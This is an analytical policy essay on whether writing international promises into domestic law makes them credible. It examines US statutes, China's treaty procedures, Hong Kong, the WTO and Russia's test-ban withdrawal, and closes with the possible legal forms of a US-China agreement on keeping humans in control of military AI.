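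They disagree more about how much the surviving law is worth. Bradley points out that Congress often writes the law to end with the agreement. In 2018 the United States had 14 free trade agreements with 20 countries, and most of the laws implementing them end on the same day as the agreement. If the United States had withdrawn from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the 1990s, an older law would have kept American tariffs at the agreed level for a year, but it let the president raise them sooner.

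The law professors David Golove and Marty Lederman had made a similar objection in Opinio Juris' *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (2008), calling Hathaway's claim only "occasionally true." Hathaway replied in Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) that they were really arguing that the two forms are equally reliable. If so, they too had given up the usual view that treaties are stronger.

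A law that stays in force after withdrawal from an agreement can remove a president's reason for withdrawing. Suppose a trade deal lets each country's goods into the other without tariffs. A new president values restoring American tariffs at 15 and keeping access to the partner's market at 10. If the American law that removed the tariffs ends with the agreement, the president gains 5 by leaving, and so leaves. If the law survives, the president would lose the market access and still be unable to restore the tariffs.

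But Congress has a good reason not to write the law this way. If the partner left first, the United States would have to keep admitting the partner's goods and get nothing in return. Congress could solve this by making the law lapse only if the partner leaves or breaks the agreement. The law for the trade agreement with South Korea instead lapses no matter which side ends the agreement.

### The chemical weapons law

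The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to impose the same ban on people under their control. It is an Article II treaty, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that carries it out. Bill Clinton vetoed one version in June 1998 because Congress had added sanctions over Iran's missile programme. Until the law passed, the government could not make private companies report on their chemicals or admit inspectors, so the United States missed the treaty's deadline for declaring its chemical industry.

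The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gave officials and courts rules to enforce. Anyone who knowingly makes, keeps or uses a chemical weapon commits a federal crime, punishable by life imprisonment or death if somebody dies. The president must name an office to deal with the treaty's international inspectors. Companies must keep records and file reports, and a judge can issue a warrant if a factory's owner refuses to let the inspectors in.

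Getting rid of the existing weapons mostly took money. Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its old chemical weapons in a 1985 law, and it funded the work for almost four decades. The statutes and funding kept the work going through seven presidencies, but the army did not finish until July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline.

If a president withdrew the United States from the convention, making a chemical weapon would still be a crime until Congress changed the law. Hathaway expects this durability from agreements approved by statute, but here Congress added it to a treaty. A domestic law that can stand on its own protects the promise, whichever way the United States approved the agreement.

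Congress also wrote a weaker promise into the act than the one the United States had made in the convention. The act lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. It also forbids anyone to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad, which makes it harder for other countries to trust the results. The act's criminal ban covers officials too, but federal prosecutors, who work for the president, would have to bring the case.

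Courts can also narrow a statute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor thumb burn, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant the act to cover such a local crime. The decision does little harm to the convention, but it shows that judges decide how far a statutory promise extends.

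### Approval without duties: SALT I

Congress can also approve an agreement without creating any duties like these. The SALT I interim agreement, which Richard Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. American arms control law required either a treaty or a statute for such limits, and Nixon chose a statute. About four months after he signed the agreement, Congress approved it by joint resolution, which has the same legal force as a statute.

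The freeze let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, including up to 950 on submarines, against 710 for the Americans. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to add a clause urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits. SALT II, the treaty that followed, set equal overall ceilings. Approval by statute therefore gave legislators a way to influence the next promise, much as the Senate can when it attaches conditions to a treaty.

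The resolution authorised Nixon to approve the agreement but did not require later presidents to observe the limits or create penalties for exceeding them. Like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the agreement let either side withdraw on six months' notice. If a president had withdrawn, a court would have had nothing in the resolution to enforce. Hathaway herself says that a president must carry out such a statute only "insofar as the statute specifies a course of action."

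Both governments kept to the freeze. Before it expired in October 1977, they announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II. Those announcements did not need a vote in Congress. Like the later, unratified SALT II limits, the promise lasted because both sides still found it useful.

### North American trade

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (CUSMA in Canada) replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Donald Trump's first administration negotiated it, and Congress approved it by statute, with votes of 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. It therefore had the support of both parties and more than two thirds of each chamber. If domestic approval can make a trade promise credible, it should have made this one credible.

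Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on most imports from Canada and Mexico (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, *The Supreme Court Update*, 2026). He declared a national emergency over drug trafficking and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives presidents broad economic powers in such emergencies. He did not leave the agreement or ask Congress to change the law. Within days of the tariff taking effect in March, he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules of origin. Much of the trade therefore continued without the tariff, but only because he chose to allow it.

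The 2020 statute gave Canada and Mexico little protection. Courts apply the later of two conflicting statutes, but the 2020 statute stated that it did not limit powers under other American laws, such as the 1977 one, unless it specifically provided otherwise. Congress had also barred private parties from suing on the basis of the agreement. The agreement itself lets each member take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security, so the United States could argue that it had not violated the agreement.

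American importers sued on a different ground. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for them by 6 votes to 3, holding that the 1977 act does not let presidents impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the decision invalidated the tariffs on Canada and Mexico along with others. The ruling was not based on the promise to Canada and Mexico, so a president with a clearer power to impose tariffs could have imposed the same ones.

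Congress has passed several laws that delegate such a power.

| Law | What it lets the president do | Use against Canada or Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers act (1977) | Restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but not impose tariffs | 25 percent tariff in 2025, which the Supreme Court struck down |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act (1962) | Set tariffs to protect national security, after an investigation | Tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars from 2025, which the ruling did not affect |
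| Section 122, Trade Act (1974) | Set tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with payments problems | Part of a worldwide replacement tariff in 2026 |
| Section 338, Tariff Act (1930) | Set tariffs of up to 50 percent on a country that discriminates against American trade | 50 percent tariff on some Canadian goods in 2026 |

The administration turned to Section 122 within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. On 20 July 2026 Trump announced the 50 percent tariff on Canadian goods. Ha's *Trump to impose 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods* (2026) lists Canada's dairy policy and Canadian bans on American alcohol among Trump's complaints. Canadian provinces had taken American alcohol off their shelves in 2025 in response to his earlier tariffs. A proclamation in the White House's *Further Modifying the Scope of Products of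 Canada* (2026) also cites discrimination over motor vehicles.

The new tariff covers less trade than the emergency tariff did, but it conflicts more directly with the agreement. It applies to the listed products even if they meet the agreement's rules, according to *Canada-U.S. Trade*, a guide from CFIB, a Canadian small business group. The United States postponed it on 18 August, the day before it was due to start, while the two governments negotiated. By November, Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, reported that about $20 billion of Canadian goods were subject to it. Trump had revised the list a week or so earlier, removing 22 categories of goods and adding others, again without a vote in Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Revises List of Canadian Goods Facing Additional 50% Tariff* (2026).

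The agreement is still in force, but its future is uncertain. It required the three countries to review it on 1 July 2026, when they could extend it for 16 years or begin annual reviews that might continue for a decade (Global News, *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?*). The United States refused the extension, citing the deal's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). The agreement will end in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it at a later review.

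Refusing to extend an agreement does not break it, and Canada and Mexico knew about the review when they signed. But the decision belonged to the executive. The 2020 statute required the administration to consult and report to Congress before the review, but did not give Congress a vote on the result. A company planning to build a factory in Mexico for the American market now has to allow for tariffs that a president can change by proclamation and an agreement that may end within ten years.

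### Powers that Congress has already given away

The North American case shows that a statutory promise can fail even though a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Congress had promised low tariffs in one law but left presidents free to raise them under others, so Trump did not need to repeal anything. A partner judging how reliable a statutory promise is therefore has to read the rest of American trade law too.

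Congress finds it hard to take such powers back. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but the House did not follow. Even if it had, Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and overriding him would have taken two thirds of both houses. Congress had originally kept the power to end an emergency without the president's signature, but it gave that up after the 1983 ruling. Thirty-four senators, enough to block a treaty in a full Senate, can now also sustain his veto when a president uses delegated powers against one of America's treaty partners.

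The Supreme Court's ruling limited the problem. Emergency powers had allowed tariffs of any size for as long as the president kept the emergency going. The remaining laws require an investigation, a finding of discrimination or an end date, and importers can ask a court to check whether the president has met those conditions. Breaking a trade promise is therefore slower and legally riskier for a president, but still possible, as Canada has found.

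Congress could better protect a future agreement by naming these laws in the statute that approves it and barring presidents from using them against a partner's goods while the partner complies. If that seemed too rigid, Congress could allow temporary tariffs that lapse unless it votes to extend them, as Section 122 tariffs already do. Supporters would then need a majority in each house to keep the tariffs, whereas opponents now need two thirds of each house to end them.

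## Legal codification in party-states, with China as the main case

A statute restrains an American president because a president cannot repeal it alone. In China, the Communist Party directs both the government that makes international promises and the legislature that writes them into law, so leaders who regret a promise can change the law too. Codification, or writing a policy or an international promise into domestic law, may therefore look like a formality there.

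Some rulers who controlled the law still found ways to make their promises believable. The classic studies of how they did this concern lenders and soldiers rather than treaty partners, but they help show what a law in a party-state would have to do to make a promise credible.

### Why lenders came to trust the English crown

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the loan, and then stopped paying interest. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

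North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, attribute the crown's later success in borrowing to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a tax. Parliament could audit government spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Any king also knew that Parliament's side had already removed two of his predecessors.

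The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Heavier borrowing would normally push interest rates up, but the rate on the crown's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the risk of default had fallen sharply.

The political scientist David Stasavage replied that a veto's effect depends on what happens if nobody agrees to a change. He noted, as Woodruff (2010) reports, that a rule against repudiating debts does not ensure that the government can raise the taxes to pay them. American treaties that need money from Congress have the same weakness.

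Parliament's veto was valuable to lenders because Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. A Parliament chosen by the king would have given lenders little protection, however many laws it passed. A foreign government that receives a promise from China is in a worse position than those lenders were, because it has no representatives in the Chinese legislature and the legislature is not independent.

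### A ruler whose supporters can remove him

An autocrat without a parliament still needs generals and officials who believe he will reward them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who promises his captains an income if they help him win power, but who would rather keep the money once he has won.

In one of Myerson's numerical examples, the leader collects 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. The leader and his rivals each have 30 captains, and each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. Keeping the promise therefore costs the leader 75 of his 90 a year. The table shows what his future income is worth to him, discounted for delay.

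| What the leader does after winning | What his captains can do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pays them | Keep supporting him | 100 |
| Cheats them | Refuse to fight when the next challenger comes | 360 |
| Cheats them | Remove him at once | 0 |

If a leader's captains can only desert him later, he does better by cheating them. They can foresee this, so they won't fight for him. The leader therefore gains from having a court, where his supporters meet, hear each other's complaints and can depose him.

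In a party-state, the senior ranks of the ruling party come closest to such a court. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and Myerson thinks the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after Stalin's death fit his model well. But he adds that a court may not protect people its members regard as outsiders. So a leader could cheat a foreign government without alarming his own supporters.

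Myerson allows for wider protection. If a leader has regularly proclaimed obedience to a constitution while building his following, his supporters may take a violation as a sign that he will cheat them next. A treaty written into law could work the same way if powerful officials depended on it, for example because their provinces relied on exports.

Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and with it the power to challenge him. A legislature whose members control no ministries or troops would not meet that condition, so a foreign partner should look at who controls them as well as what the law requires.

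### How China approves a treaty

A law of December 1990 sets China's rules for making treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1990). The State Council, China's cabinet, decides whether to negotiate and sign the main agreements, and the premier or the foreign minister signs the negotiators' credentials. The later steps depend on the agreement's subject.

| Kind of agreement | Approval after signature |
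|---|---|
| Peace and friendship treaties, borders, extradition, anything inconsistent with Chinese law, and agreements whose parties require ratification | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
| Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council |
| All remaining agreements | None, though the department concerned must file or register the text |

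The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 members and usually meets once a year. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, does most of the legislating in between. When the committee approves a treaty, China's president ratifies it.

Article 19 of China's 1990 law requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it. This is the mirror principle, which some American scholars recommend and American presidents have mostly ignored. If only the written rules mattered, China's major treaties would be harder to leave than those of the United States.

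In practice, the Standing Committee is rarely an obstacle to ratification. China signed a convention creating an international mediation organisation on 30 May 2025, and its ratification was on the agenda for a session starting on 24 June (NPC Observer, 2025). The committee ratified extradition treaties with Zimbabwe and Suriname at a single meeting in December 2024 (CGTN, 2024). It can also meet at short notice, as it did when it announced an emergency session in February 2026 with two days' notice (NPC Observer, *NPC Calendar*, 2026).

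A partner therefore has little reason to fear that China will sign a treaty and then fail to get it approved, but because the vote is so easy to win, it is a poor signal of commitment.

The Party's approval is decisive. Article 5 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in the translation Xinhua published, puts foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership." Article 9 gives strategy and coordination to a central leading body, in practice a Party commission under Xi Jinping. The Party also controls the legislature's agenda. Its central leadership must approve each five-year legislative plan (NPC Observer, 2023), and the NPC Standing Committee's annual plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), requires legislators to report major questions to the Party centre.

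Neither plan lists a revision of the 1990 treaty law, though both leave room for unlisted bills. The State Council has updated its part of the treaty-making process. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022) describes rules, in force since January 2023, that set deadlines for officials and bar local governments from making treaties without authorisation.

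Article 30 of China's foreign relations law commits the country to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. Under Article 31, applying a treaty must not undermine sovereignty, national security or "public interests." An official who wanted to set a treaty aside could cite Article 31 at home, but it would not excuse China under international law.

### What a law can add

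Even a powerful leader cannot inspect every factory, but a law gives inspectors a rule to enforce and a penalty to threaten. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, China agreed to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Some Chinese producers had apparently broken a promise that the leadership wanted to keep. Emissions soon fell again after the government increased its inspections, but China had banned production for years before it enforced the ban properly.

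A published law also lets outsiders compare the promise with the instructions officials have received. Foreign companies can quote the law in a dispute with a local government. China has to publish any treaty the Standing Committee approves, while the State Council decides how to publish the rest.

Drafting a law usually forces ministries to settle their differences, so a finished law is some evidence of agreement within the elite. It is better evidence than a leader's speech, but near-unanimous votes make it hard to tell how strong the agreement is. Disagreement has occasionally become public. In April 1999 an amendment to introduce a fuel tax failed in the Standing Committee by one vote, though the committee passed it that October.

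Repealing a law leaves a public record, so other governments can see the reversal and respond. But leaders can also leave the law in place and tell officials to stop applying it, which is much harder to see from abroad.

The objections are more serious when the leaders want to break the promise. Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, and in 2017 China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. No opposition party can campaign to restore a broken promise or use parliament to expose a violation. The Standing Committee also changes laws routinely. It adopted 14 revised laws in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Democracies also amend their laws often, but in China nobody outside the leadership can stop an amendment.

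The best-known written limit on a Chinese leader was the 1982 constitution's rule that a president could serve only two consecutive terms. On 25 February 2018, state media published a proposal to remove the limit, and the NPC approved it two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2. If a constitutional rule could not limit the leader's own time in office, an ordinary statute is unlikely to hold him to a promise made to foreigners. Codification in China should therefore do more to make officials carry out a promise than to stop leaders from abandoning it.

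### What researchers have found about autocracies

Leaders who make a public threat and then back down may be punished at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that an autocrat faces this cost too if other members of the elite can coordinate to remove him and foreigners can see that they can. Many had assumed that only democracies could impose audience costs.

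Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking whether the target of a threat or show of force responded with military action. A believable threat should meet less resistance. She found that single-party regimes met resistance about as often as democracies did, while personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates the party and the army, met it more often. This fits Myerson's view that a ruler gains from having a court.

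Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser criticised this kind of evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They pointed out that most disputes in the standard data involve no explicit demand backed by a threat, so a lack of resistance may not mean that the other state believed a threat. Threats also differ from promises, because a party elite might punish a leader for looking weak in a crisis but be happy to see him cheat a rival country.

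Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez studied cooperation directly in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014). They expected autocracies to cooperate more if their leaders answered to others, could not easily change policy and were fairly open about their actions. Using a large set of events reported in the news between 1990 and 2004, they found that single-party regimes generally cooperated more than other autocracies. But an offer of aid or a friendly meeting counts as cooperation in this data whether or not anyone later keeps a promise, so the results are better evidence of how often states work together than of how reliable they are.

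Investors face a problem similar to a treaty partner's, since a government can seize a factory after they build it. Myerson argues in a later model that investors may avoid a tightly controlled state because its ruler runs little political risk by taking their assets. A legislature might reassure them. Joseph Wright, in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008), found that legislatures were associated with higher investment and growth in single-party and military regimes, but not in personalist regimes or monarchies.

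In *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk* (2014), Nathan Jensen, Edmund Malesky and Stephen Weymouth looked for the reason. They found that stronger legislatures in autocracies were associated with better legal protection for shareholders against company insiders, but not with a lower risk that the government itself would seize property. An authoritarian legislature may therefore help to control other people's behaviour but not the ruler's.

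These studies mostly compare types of regime. None compares promises a government wrote into law with promises the same government did not, which is the comparison a treaty partner would want. Rulers who need cooperation may be the ones who create institutions, so the institutions may explain only part of the results. The studies attribute the favourable results for single-party regimes to a party elite that can restrain its leader, so those results apply less clearly to China as Xi has gathered more power.

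### Hong Kong

Few international promises have been codified as thoroughly as China's promises on Hong Kong. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and independent courts, that it would keep its existing freedoms, and that these policies would remain unchanged for 50 years. It also promised to write these policies into a Basic Law, which the NPC adopted in 1990.

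The Basic Law gave Hong Kong its own institutions, including a court of final appeal and a partly elected legislature. Changes to the electoral system needed the support of two thirds of that legislature. Opposition members used this requirement in 2015 to defeat a plan for choosing the city's chief executive that was based on terms set in Beijing.

The same law gave final authority to Beijing, where the Standing Committee could interpret it and apply certain national laws in Hong Kong by adding them to an annex. After the mass protests of 2019, the committee used that annex to impose a national security law on 30 June 2020. It voted unanimously, and the public saw the full text only when the law took effect late that night. The security law creates broad offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, lets the chief executive choose which judges can hear national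 security cases, and overrides any Hong Kong law that conflicts with it.

In March 2021 the committee rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. It enlarged the legislature from 70 seats to 90 but cut the number of directly elected members from 35 to 20, and it required a separate committee to vet every candidate. Legislators also lost their veto over future changes to the rules.

Britain called the security law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration, and in March 2021 it declared China in ongoing non-compliance. China denies any breach. It argues that national security was always the central government's responsibility, that Hong Kong had failed for more than 20 years to pass the security legislation the Basic Law required, and that the new election rules ensure that "patriots" govern the city. Chinese officials also say the declaration gave Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong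 after 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

Even on China's reading, the partner's protection depended on how China's legislature chose to use its powers. An independent court cannot enforce a promise against a legislature with authority over it, and Hong Kong's highest court accepted in February 2021 that it could not strike down any part of the security law.

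Codification did have effects. Hong Kong kept its own currency, customs territory and common law courts, and for two decades its opposition could win seats and block bills. The written standard also made the reversal obvious. Britain responded by offering millions of Hong Kong residents a route to British citizenship, which penalized China but did not restore what Hong Kong had lost.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

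China also used domestic law to carry out the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. According to a 2018 government white paper, officials reviewed about 2,300 national laws and rules and 190,000 local ones. China's average tariff fell from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent in 2010. It had also promised to let all companies import and export within three years. A revised Foreign Trade Law replaced the approval system with simple registration in July 2004, a few months early.

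China has often changed its laws after losing a case at the WTO. In 2009 a panel found fault with a clause in its copyright law that denied protection to works the authorities had banned. The Standing Committee amended the clause in February 2010. A legislature that puts up little resistance can help a treaty partner when the leadership has decided to comply.

Other promises required more than changing the written rules. China had agreed to open its market for card payments to foreign companies by the end of 2006. A WTO panel ruled against it in 2012, and the government announced new licensing rules a few years later. These rules allowed foreign companies in, but officials decided when they could start, and American Express did not receive its licence until 2020.

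China maintains that it has fulfilled its commitments, but the US Trade Representative told Congress in 2018 that supporting China's entry on those terms had been a mistake, and accused China of still favouring state industries and pressing foreign companies to hand over technology. Such pressure can be informal, so a partner may find nothing to object to in the published law. In 2019, during the trade war with the United States, the NPC passed a law forbidding officials to force these transfers. The law made the standard clearer, but foreign companies still had to prove that an official had pressured them.

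China wrote both its Hong Kong promises and its trade promises into law, so codification alone cannot explain why it kept more of its trade promises. Trading partners could take China to a tribunal and retaliate with tariffs. Chinese exporters and reform-minded officials also wanted the market access and reforms that came with WTO membership. Britain had no tribunal to turn to over Hong Kong, and by 2020 China's leadership regarded the people there who most wanted the promises kept as a threat.

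China can also change its laws to suit new priorities. In December 2025 it again revised the Foreign Trade Law that had helped it meet its deadline in 2004. Xinhua's *China adopts revised Foreign Trade Law* (2025) reports that the new version commits China to align with demanding international trade rules and adds provisions on protecting sovereignty and security. When the commitment to trade rules conflicts with the sovereignty and security provisions, China's partners will learn which matters more.

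### Russia's vote to undo a vote

A legislature's veto over leaving a treaty does little to constrain a president if the legislature does what he wants, as Russia shows. Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had approved the treaty by 298 votes to 74. Russian law requires parliament to pass another law before the country can undo such a ratification.

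On 5 October 2023 Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia could withdraw its ratification to match the United States. The Duma gave its final approval on 18 October by 415 votes to none. The upper house agreed unanimously a week later, and Putin signed the law on 2 November, four weeks after his suggestion.

Russia followed its own rules more faithfully than American presidents have followed the mirror principle, yet the parliamentary votes in 2023 did not restrain Putin at all. They may even have helped him present the decision as the will of the nation. The 74 votes against ratification in 2000 at least showed other countries that the treaty had opponents, whereas the unanimous votes in 2023 mainly showed that nobody in parliament was willing to oppose the president.

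The practical effect was limited because the test ban was not in force. Russia also remained under two restraints that did not depend on the Duma, its signature on the treaty and its government's statement that it would not test unless the United States did.

China signed the same treaty in 1996, and its government sent it to the legislature in about 2000. The Standing Committee had still not approved it 25 years later. The committee has had enough time, since it can schedule a mediation convention within four weeks of signature. More plausibly, China's leaders have chosen to wait for the United States. Foreign governments should be sceptical when a party-state blames its legislature for a delay.

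### Rules made by a ministry

Much Chinese law never goes through the legislature. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, 23 of them in artificial intelligence. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management that targets no particular country.

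The list shows how China might carry out an international promise, though it is not one itself. Companies and customs officers would learn from it which transfers to stop, and foreign governments could read it. The ministries can also act before the rules are final. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

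The ministries can loosen such a list as easily as they tighten it, so a partner relying on an export ban would have to allow for them lifting it quickly. In August 2020, while the Chinese company ByteDance was under American pressure to sell the video app TikTok, the ministries added content-recommendation technology to the list. This gave Beijing a say in the sale within days, without a vote in the legislature.

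A statute would take longer to change and would show that the Party's central leadership had endorsed the rule. China has no general law on AI yet. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists legislation on the "healthy development" of AI only among subjects for research and drafting, with no date for a vote.

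## Which legal form would give weight to an AI agreement

The United States and China have no treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Their latest promise about it became public on 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a CNBC television interview that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

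### What governments have promised so far

It is hard to tell from Bessent's words how much the two leaders promised. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A decision to fire at a single truck is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so it is unclear whether the promise covers it. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. American reporting law does not cover non-binding oral promises, so Congress may never receive a text.

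The word "involved" could also mean different things in Washington and Beijing. The Pentagon's rule requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, this allows a commander to study the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then operates on its own, without a person controlling it by hand. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the rule's review process for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, but Congress has no vote on it.

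Other governments have made broader promises about military AI that are also non-binding. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By that November, 32 states had endorsed it, but China had not. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) quotes a description of it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines." According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has since reported a "Political Understanding" with almost the same title to Congress as a non-binding instrument.

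Several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers civilian AI, on 9 November 2026. The companies promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," a condition that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The French group CeSIA complained that the document lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

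Official lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian list had six governments and ten companies, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The call is open to new signatories, which may explain why Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, but not why that list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China.

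The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three from member states.

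The United States signed the convention on the first day, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies creating AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). China has not signed. The convention also excludes national defence, so it would not cover the promise Bessent described even if both countries joined.

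### Calls for more in Congress

Some American legislators want a firmer agreement. On 14 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). He compared it to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

Nine days later, 17 senators wrote to Trump before his September summit with Xi. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement. The passages it quotes ask for discussions on standards for developing and testing AI, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides comply.

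The quoted passages do not specify a legal form, and the senators did not promise to vote for whatever deal Trump negotiates. Seventeen senators are 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty needs in a full Senate. The letter is still useful to China as evidence that some of Trump's opponents would support a deal with verification. It is more informative than silence because the senators would have to explain a later change of mind.

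### A law on arms limits

A president who wants to limit AI by agreement may not be free to choose the legal form. The law that required Richard Nixon to seek approval for SALT I still exists, although Congress narrowed it in 1994. It is now section 2573(b) of title 22 of the US Code. GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives both the current and earlier wording.

The current version forbids action under "this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner," except through a treaty or "further affirmative legislation" by Congress. The word "further" suggests that a president would need a new law and could not rely on an existing general one. A law passed before the negotiations should be enough if Congress wrote it to authorize such an agreement.

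The section probably does not cover non-binding promises, because they do not "obligate" the United States. Trump could therefore promise a limit in a joint statement even if he could not accept the same limit in a binding agreement without Congress. This gives presidents a reason to choose the weaker form for the agreements that Congress most wanted to control.

It is also unclear whether an AI model is an armament. A system that guides missiles probably is, but a commercial chatbot probably isn't, even if the army could use the same technology. Congress has not defined "militarily significant" in this section either. Congress added the phrase in 1994, and before then the law covered any obligation to limit armaments.

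The 1994 change also replaced "any other law" with "any other Act." A president could argue that an agreement based only on the Constitution is not made under an act, so the section does not apply. Legislators could answer that this reading would let presidents avoid the section whenever they liked. A court might never decide the question, because few people would have standing to sue.

### A policy on nuclear weapons

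The other relevant statute is more specific but weaker. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress put a similar principle into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) pointed out the similarity. The similarity is weak evidence that the summit produced the law, because congressional committees start drafting the annual defence bill months before it passes.

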